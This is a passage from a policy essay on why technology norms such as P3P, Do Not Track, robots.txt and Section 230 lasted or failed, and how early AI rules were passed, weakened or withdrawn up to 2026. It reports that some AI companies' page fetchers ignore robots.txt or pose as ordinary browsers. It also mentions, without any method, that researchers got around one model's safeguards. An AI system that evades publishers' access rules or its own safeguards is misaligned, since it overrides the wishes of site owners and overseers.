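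P3P may also have done harm by delaying stronger rules. Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, reports another critic's view that it was a "Pretext for Privacy Procrastination" that drew attention away from enforceable law. If so, even voluntary measures can do harm.

Do Not Track was much simpler. A browser added a short signal to each page request to indicate that the user did not want to be tracked. By the end of 2012, Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome could all send it, so the standard had overcome the lack of browser support that stopped P3P. But the signal did nothing unless websites and advertisers chose to act on it, and doing so would cost them revenue.

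W3C set up a working group in 2011 to agree on what the Do Not Track signal required, but its members disagreed about what counted as tracking. In 2012, Microsoft decided to turn the signal on by default in its next browser. Advertisers objected that a default did not express anyone's choice, and many refused to honour it. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a major advertising group, left the talks in 2013, as Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported. The Federal Trade Commission supported the idea but had no specific power to enforce it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part, later said that the talks could have succeeded only if failure would have been worse for the industry than a deal (quoted by Secure Privacy). W3C closed the group in January 2019. The final note, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, explains that too few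 companies had adopted the standard to justify taking it further.

Do Not Track failed as a voluntary norm, but it gave legislators a tested mechanism to use once they were willing to compel companies. Users can send sites a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, to opt out of having their data sold or shared, and California requires businesses to honour it. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other violations. A 2025 California law also requires browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

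### How robots.txt held for nearly thirty years

A search engine finds pages with a crawler, a program that follows links from site to site. In 1993 and 1994, some crawlers overwhelmed websites with rapid requests, and others visited pages that were useless to them or that triggered actions such as casting a vote. Martijn Koster, a web developer, proposed that each site publish a file called robots.txt listing the areas that crawlers should avoid. A site could set rules for all crawlers or for particular ones by name.

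The participants on a mailing list for crawler authors agreed on the robots.txt format in June 1994. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) states that it is "not enforced by anybody", and it hardly needed to be. Within days, Koster (1994) announced that most crawlers in operation already followed the convention or soon would. Few people had to agree, and a site could start using the file without waiting for others.

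The convention also suited the companies that later built large search engines. The file steered their crawlers away from worthless pages, and publishers let the crawlers in because search results brought visitors. A search engine that ignored the file would have gained little and might have lost the cooperation of sites it needed. Gary Illyes of Google writes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that the protocol worked as a de facto standard for more than 20 years.

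The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a formal version in September 2022, less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, of which Koster is the lead author, says crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

### What AI crawlers do

AI companies use crawlers to collect training data. Their chatbots also use "fetchers", which open web pages to answer a user's question. Both can use a publisher's work without sending it many readers. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini et al., 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary only 1% of the time. Because AI companies have less to offer in return, publishers have more reason to refuse permission, and the companies have more to lose by asking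 for it.

In early 2025, researchers at Duke University changed the robots.txt rules on websites and observed how crawlers responded. They found that crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter rules (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*). A high average compliance rate can therefore hide weak protection for sites with strict rules.

Later in 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* and found rules for AI crawlers in about 7% of them. They also set up their own server and found that ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher, opened pages that the server's robots.txt file disallowed. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that the fetcher obeyed such rules. The company removed that statement in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed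 URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). It now says the rules may not apply because a person asked for the page. Google and Perplexity take a similar view of their own fetchers, while Anthropic says all its crawlers and fetchers respect the file.

Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two websites they controlled and recorded every request to see how the services' fetchers behaved. Anthropic's fetcher had checked robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers never saw OpenAI's or xAI's fetchers check it. No fetcher broke a rule, because the test sites allowed all crawlers, but a fetcher that never reads robots.txt cannot follow it. xAI's fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks, which makes it hard for publishers to notice and even harder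 to block.

TollBit, a company that charges AI services for access to websites, has published the most widely quoted figures. TollBit (2025) reported that the share of AI requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday gives 30% for the end of 2025, although another press account of the same quarter gives just over 13%. TollBit profits from publishers' worries, and its measure can rise even when crawlers have not changed. For example, if a crawler ignores every robots.txt file and sites go from disallowing 3% of the pages it requests to disallowing 13%, the share of its requests that break a rule rises from 3% to 13%. Publishers did add many restrictions over this period, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from worse conduct by crawlers.

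The dispute over fetchers is partly about what the 1994 norm covers. The norm was meant for programs that roam the web on their own. A fetcher opens one page at a person's request, much as a browser does, but the person may never see the page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reuse stored copies to answer other users' questions, which a browser does not do.

An attempt to update the norm has stalled. In January 2025, the IETF set up a group to let publishers state how AI may use their work, and it expected to finish by September. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains that participants then objected that a preference about "AI" could cover almost anything, because AI is a technique used throughout search engines. The group began to define purposes instead, such as training a model. The August draft of *AI Preference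 Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still warned that its contents did not reflect consensus. Agreement was much easier in 1994, when the people writing crawlers were on one mailing list and had little money at stake.

Some publishers now rely on barriers instead. In September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, began blocking AI training crawlers and fetchers by default on pages with advertisements, though only for new domains. This can stop crawlers that identify themselves but works less well against those that pose as browsers, so the burden may fall mostly on companies that are open about their crawlers.

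### One statute that stuck and one that missed

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, when about 40 million people worldwide used the internet. A New York court had ruled the previous year that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Services that moderated nothing seemed safer. Section 230 removed this disincentive to moderate. It bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and it protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

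In 1997, a federal appeals court read Section 230 broadly, protecting online services even after someone had told them about a defamatory post. Social networks, video sites and online marketplaces then grew under this protection. Both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for the law's repeal in 2020, but the most important change so far is a 2018 exception for sex trafficking. Large companies depend on the law, and many Democrats want platforms to remove more content while many Republicans want them to remove less. Congress may therefore be unable to replace Section 230, even if it would not pass the law today.

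Winter and Bullock use the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to show how badly legislators forecast technology. Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make endless perfect copies. After they negotiated at length with electronics manufacturers, Congress required digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but not copies of copies. The act also made manufacturers pay a small royalty on each recorder and blank tape, and it protected consumers from lawsuits over home copying.

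The compromise left out general-purpose computers. By the late 1990s, people were copying music onto hard drives and sharing it online. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not covered by the Act because it copied music from a computer. The Act is still in force, but few people buy the devices it covers.

Section 230 covers any "interactive computer service", a phrase broad enough to include companies nobody had imagined in 1996, whereas the 1992 Act describes particular machines. Broad wording helped Section 230 survive, but it also extended the immunity to services whose risks Congress had never considered. Whether the immunity covers text that a chatbot writes is still disputed. Section 230 is the more worrying precedent for anyone who wants reversible rules, because an outdated rule about tape recorders does little harm if it is never repealed.

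### Comparing the historical cases

The table brings together these six cases and the eight from biology, space and weapons.

| Norm | Cost of compliance | Who had to agree | Institution | Detecting breaches | Fit with later technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA guidelines | Low and falling | One agency | NIH | Moderate | Good after revisions | Lasted |
| 14-day embryo rule | Almost none until 2016 | One country at a time | Regulator in Britain | Moderate | Poor for embryo models | Lasted, under pressure |
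| Gene-editing call | High for ambitious scientists | Every capable laboratory | None | Hard | Good | Breached by 2018 |
| Outer Space Treaty | Low | Two superpowers at first | UN committee, no inspectors | Hard | Good so far | Lasted |
| Moon Agreement | None yet, perhaps high later | All space powers | None yet | Easy | Untested | Fallow |
| Balloon declaration | Low, then high | All major powers | None | Easy | Good, in its wording | Dead letter |
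| Blinding-laser ban | Low | Major military powers | Treaty meetings | Moderate | Good so far | Lasted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | High for some states | Most states | Inspectors | Hard without inspections | Good | Mostly held |
| Fair information practices | Low at first, higher in modern law | One legislature at a time | OECD, then regulators | Hard | Good | Lasted |
| P3P | Modest | Browser makers and websites | W3C until 2007 | Hard, apart from coding errors | Narrow | Failed |
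| Do Not Track | High for advertisers | Browser makers, websites and advertisers | W3C, without enforcement | Hard | Good | Failed, then returned in law |
| robots.txt | Low for search engines, higher for AI services | Each crawler operator | IETF from 2022, without enforcement | Easy unless crawlers hide | Disputed for fetchers | Held for decades, now eroding |
| Section 230 | None for services | One legislature | Courts | Not applicable | Broad | Entrenched |
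| Audio Home Recording Act | Low | One legislature | Copyright Office | Easy | Poor | In force but obsolete |

The burden of compliance best fits the pattern of which norms lasted. Six norms were or became burdensome for someone with the power to break them. Four of these, the gene-editing call, the balloon declaration, Do Not Track and robots.txt, had nobody to enforce them, and all have failed or are eroding. The other two, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and modern data law, have inspectors or regulators behind them and have mostly survived. Norms that were easy to follow usually lasted without much enforcement, but P3P and the Audio Home Recording Act failed despite being easy to follow.

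Norms also did better when adopters didn't have to wait for one another. A country could pass a data protection law, or a site could publish a robots.txt file, and benefit at once. P3P, by contrast, was of little use until both websites and browsers supported it. An AI incident-reporting format is therefore more likely to succeed if it helps the first company that uses it than if it is useless until the whole industry joins.

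The other two factors, how visible violations are and how generally a rule is worded, fit less well. The balloon declaration collapsed even though nobody could hide an air raid, and data law has lasted although misuse of personal data is hard to see. General wording helped the fair information practices and Section 230, but the balloon declaration also covered "other new methods" and still failed.

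Fourteen well-remembered cases cannot establish any of this, and anyone who rates them already knows how they ended. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no case. Chance could also produce an impressive pattern. If a coin toss decided each factor in each case, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of the five factors would match the outcome, or its opposite, in 11 or more of the 14 cases. The cases are also not independent, since the designers of Do Not Track knew what had happened to P3P.

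A fairer test would be to take a complete list, such as every W3C standard or OECD recommendation from a given decade, and rate each item on the information available when it was adopted, before looking up what became of it.

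## What has happened to early AI rules

Nobody has a complete list of AI policies to rate in that way. But since about 2017, governments, companies and research groups have tried so many measures that together they form an unplanned portfolio. Several have developed into law, and others ended within two years. Anyone building a portfolio deliberately would need to know why the outcomes differed.

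### Principles, pledges and company frameworks

The earliest measures were lists of principles. In January 2017, AI researchers endorsed 23 principles at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, but the guidelines differed on what these principles required.

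Such principles are easy to adopt and easy to abandon. After protests by its employees, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The most durable product of the period may be the definition of an AI system in the OECD's 2019 principles. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 AI law both use versions of it.

In July 2023, the White House persuaded seven leading AI developers to make eight specific commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text of the commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies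 scored zero, although some of the 16 hardly develop models.

These scores count only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Actual compliance could be higher, since companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. It could also be lower, since the researchers relied on the companies' own statements. The White House had set up no monitoring that could establish actual compliance. The scores also can't show how much the companies would have done without the commitments.

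At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Of the 20 companies that signed, eight had still not published a framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviewed the commitments.

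The other twelve frameworks are mostly if-then rules that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" that leave the company free not to act.

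Some companies had also weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. If a company doesn't record its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it dropped a safeguard because it was useless or because it was expensive. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under provisions like this, one company's weaker standards can lead others to weaken theirs.

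### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Legislators later wrote parts of these frameworks into law, but California first tried a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required the largest developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy industry opposition, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

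Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and that September he signed SB 53, a narrower bill along those lines. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

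New York narrowed its RAISE Act within months of enacting it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, expecting legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the amendments removed a ban on models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53 (72 hours) and higher fines (up to $3 million for repeated violations).

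Illinois then passed SB 315, which adds outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). California had proposed annual audits in SB 1047, but that bill failed. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the Illinois one. The EU's code of practice also requires a framework, which developers submit to the EU's AI Office. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

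Legislators on two continents drew on the voluntary frameworks, as supporters of seeding would hope. But the American laws mostly require companies to have a framework and let them decide much of its content. California and New York both dropped their bans on unreasonably risky releases before the bans had applied to anyone.

### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department began using it in January 2024 to make developers report their safety tests. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts that Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office and called the reporting requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices". The Commerce Department later abandoned its plan for a permanent rule.

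By then, officials had about a year of experience with the reports. They could have used it to judge whether the information was worth collecting, but the government does not seem to have published such a review. A favourable review would probably have made no difference, since Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the order.

Less than 17 months later, the same administration was asking developers to show officials their models before release. The programme is officially voluntary, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it has become compulsory approval in practice, noting that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The administration reportedly finalised a detailed framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration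 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Companies and researchers could read the 2023 duty and criticise its threshold, but they can't do this with an unpublished framework, so the government will hear less about the framework's mistakes. Parts of the 2023 order survive elsewhere. SB 53 uses the order's figure of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and the federal testing centre set up under Biden still operates.

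### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It aimed to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. Almost immediately, he, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, signed a letter promising to revise it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

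The act had set up a task force to review it, and the task force reported before the 2025 legislative session. Legislators failed to agree on changes that spring and again in a special session in August, so they moved the act's starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis then replaced the task force with his own working group, as the state's chamber of commerce had recommended. Woodruff (2026), in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, notes that the working group's meetings were not fully public. The group published a draft replacement for the act in March 2026.

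On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that it violated free speech by embedding the state's views in AI systems. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. On April 27, a federal court granted a joint request from xAI and Colorado to suspend enforcement. The suspension also covers any replacement passed in that legislative session (Kelley Drye, 2026).

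Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1 and passed it by May 12, with votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it two days later.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users of AI | Left to existing discrimination law |
| Managing risk | A formal programme and annual impact assessments | No requirement |
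| Reports to the attorney general | Known or foreseeable discrimination | No requirement |
| Informing people | Detailed notices before and after a decision | A short notice before, and an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| Appeals | Right to appeal | Human review where commercially reasonable |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The lawsuit probably did not shape the new text, though it may have made legislators hurry. The working group had published its draft in March, about three weeks before xAI sued, and legislators adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Federal pressure also began before the suit, as Trump had criticised the Colorado law in a December 2025 executive order. Rodriguez told a committee that the new bill reflected the administration's different approach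 to regulation, and he also blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent to influence policy.

A coalition of labour and consumer groups also welcomed the compromise, so lobbying does not fully explain it. But Rodriguez complained that it had been "whittled down to no testing". He won one concession. The working group's draft gave companies 90 days to correct a violation before facing penalties, while the final law gives them 60 and ends that right in 2030.

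The replacement may not operate on time either. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (EPIC, 2026) suggests the changes could make some or all of xAI's claims moot, because they removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged.

### Learning from a law that never applied

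Colorado's legislators learned from two years of argument which definitions businesses considered unworkable and what kind of bill could pass. Legislators elsewhere could learn from this too. Connecticut, where two broad bills had failed, passed a narrower one in 2026. But Colorado's legislators did not learn whether impact assessments reduce discrimination, because the law never required anyone to complete one.

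Companies still paid for some of the preparation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon think many had probably adopted procedures that the replacement does not require. In Listokin's example, a government that spends $20 introducing Policy B and then returns to Policy A before B starts has $480 left, rather than the $500 it would have had if it had done nothing. Cancelling can still be right if officials are convinced that the trial would fail, since they avoid the rest of its cost. Colorado's officials had little evidence that it would. The US Chamber of Commerce complained in October 2026 that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what even the new rules would cost businesses (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

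New York City learned more from a smaller law that it enforced. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted one. Outsiders can't tell whether many employers broke the law or few used the tools it covers, because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Legislators can fix this specific flaw, which became visible only because the law was in force.

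Colorado could still learn from the replacement law. Companies that use covered tools must offer human review of unfavourable decisions and keep records for three years, so the attorney general could ask a sample of these companies how often reviewers overturn the tool's decision. A low rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that reviewers defer to it. To tell which, the state could have other reviewers judge the same cases without seeing the tool's output. However, the new law dropped the assessments and reports that would have provided the most direct evidence of discrimination, the problem the original act was meant to address.

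### Fewer broad laws and more narrow ones

Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 AI bills that had become law by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. If the two counts cover similar bills, about one in fourteen had passed. The number of states that had passed any fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, so the average number of laws in those states rose.

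Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. States instead regulated particular products and uses, passing 14 laws on companion chatbots, up from two in 2025. At least six laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. New York's Senate was an exception, passing a broad bill similar to Colorado's original act.

Narrow laws can still be severe. Engine reports that Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and allowed private lawsuits for damages of $150,000. Minnesota banned tools that create fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued over that law too, but it took effect on August 1. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to block it mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue.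 The different results in Colorado and Minnesota therefore do not show that narrow laws are legally safer.

### What a patchwork costs

Companies often argue that following many different state laws costs more than following one national law. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the cost for AI. Engine warns that a start-up with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations, but gives no dollar figure.

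In the best-known estimate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated in 2022 that 50 different state privacy laws would cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year in out-of-state compliance. That situation has not occurred, since many states still have no general privacy law.

The cost also depends on how much the laws overlap. Suppose complying with one state's AI law costs a company $50,000. Complying with twelve unrelated laws would cost $600,000. If the company can reuse four-fifths of its work in each additional state, complying with all twelve would cost $160,000. California, New York and Illinois have kept their frontier AI laws similar, so the extra cost there is probably small compared with the budgets of the developers they cover. Chatbot laws vary more and apply to much smaller companies.

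Official estimates can help regulators cut costs. In 2025, California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions, mostly by excluding about 90% of the businesses originally covered. It estimated that the changes would reduce first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. The agency knew roughly how much its changes would save, but not how many harmful decisions the original rules would have prevented.

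### Federal attempts to override the states

After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025, supporters tried and failed to add one to the annual defence bill. In December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centres.

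The threat may not explain the fall from 39 states to 29. If states feared losing money, those with the most broadband funding at stake should have been the most cautious. States that had passed AI laws by July did have less at stake on average, $742 million against $921 million for the others. But Babwah Brennen calculates that this pattern would reverse once California passed an AI law, as he expected, with averages of $874 million for states with AI laws and $780 million for the others. Republican and Democratic states had also passed AI laws at similar rates.

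The order may have affected which subjects states legislated on more than how many laws they passed, since many of the new laws dealt with areas it had exempted. But chatbots and data centres would have attracted attention anyway. By mid-June, the White House had given no sign of withholding money or of suing a state itself, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), although the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado. Congress had not passed an override by early December.

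### Later deadlines in Europe

The main duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, under the EU's AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law that postponed the sandbox deadline also delayed these duties, to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. The duties for general-purpose models, including those above the compute threshold, have applied since August 2025.

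Legislators had practical reasons for the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed were late and some countries had not chosen authorities to enforce the rules. Officials could see these problems without applying the law, and enforcing duties that nobody could clearly follow would have taught them little. But Cooley also cites concerns about regulatory burden, and a delay satisfies both companies that want weaker rules and those that need more time.

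For most high-risk systems, the first evidence of whether the duties work will arrive at least 16 months later than planned. The delay also gives opponents another chance to change the duties before they apply, as happened in Colorado.

### Eighteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the order was likely based on a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power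 for chips but never so broadly.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. On June 26, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely. Fable 5 returned the next day.

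The order was easy to withdraw because one department could end it without a vote or a court ruling. Some of its effects have outlasted it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) adds in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could complicate Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

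New evidence seems to have influenced this decision more than most. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of the risks when he withdrew the controls. But Anthropic says that government testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the order may not have been necessary. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security examined the case, so outsiders could not judge whether the order had removed a real danger or a harmless product.

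### Evidence, politics and lawsuits

Seven early measures that officials blocked, ended, narrowed or postponed give a rough idea of how such decisions happen:

| Measure | What happened | Experience available | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | None | Governor's objections and industry opposition |
| 2023 reporting duty | Revoked in January 2025 | About a year of reports | Change of president |
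| Utah's disclosure duty | Narrowed in 2025 | Less than a year | Early complaints |
| RAISE Act's ban on risky models | Removed in March 2026 | None | Political deal to match California |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Replaced in May 2026 | None | Industry and federal pressure, and the governor's doubts |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed in July 2026 | None, but clear signs of unreadiness | Late preparation and concern about burdens |
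| Order against two Anthropic models | Lifted in June 2026 | 18 days, with new tests | New safeguards and negotiation |

Four of the seven measures had never applied to anyone. Officials had some experience with the other three, but they clearly used it only in Utah and in the Anthropic case. None of the seven decisions followed a published evaluation of whether the measure had reduced harm. The choice of cases affects these counts, and assigning a single main cause to each is partly guesswork. Still, politics and lobbying explain more of the changes than evidence about results does. Litigation seems to have mattered mostly by delaying enforcement, since Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

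Legislators can learn something from political pressure. Companies know more than they do about what complying with a rule will cost, and some of the companies' complaints about Colorado's definitions were probably right. But companies have reason to oppose any expensive rule, even one whose benefits far exceed its costs. If legislators mainly respond to such complaints, the rules that survive will be the ones that cost companies the least. That fits the frontier laws, which kept disclosure requirements but lost the bans on risky models.

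Early AI rules have so far been much easier to remove than research on government agencies suggests. This should reassure people who fear that every early mistake will become permanent, but removal improves a portfolio only if weak rules are more likely to be removed than good ones. Suppose three of ten early rules are good, and political shifts lead a government to remove five of the ten at random. Of the five that remain, 1.5 are good on average, so the share of good rules is still 30%. If the government instead used an evaluation to decide, and kept 80% of the good rules and 20% of the weak ones, about 3.8 rules would remain and 63% of them would be good.
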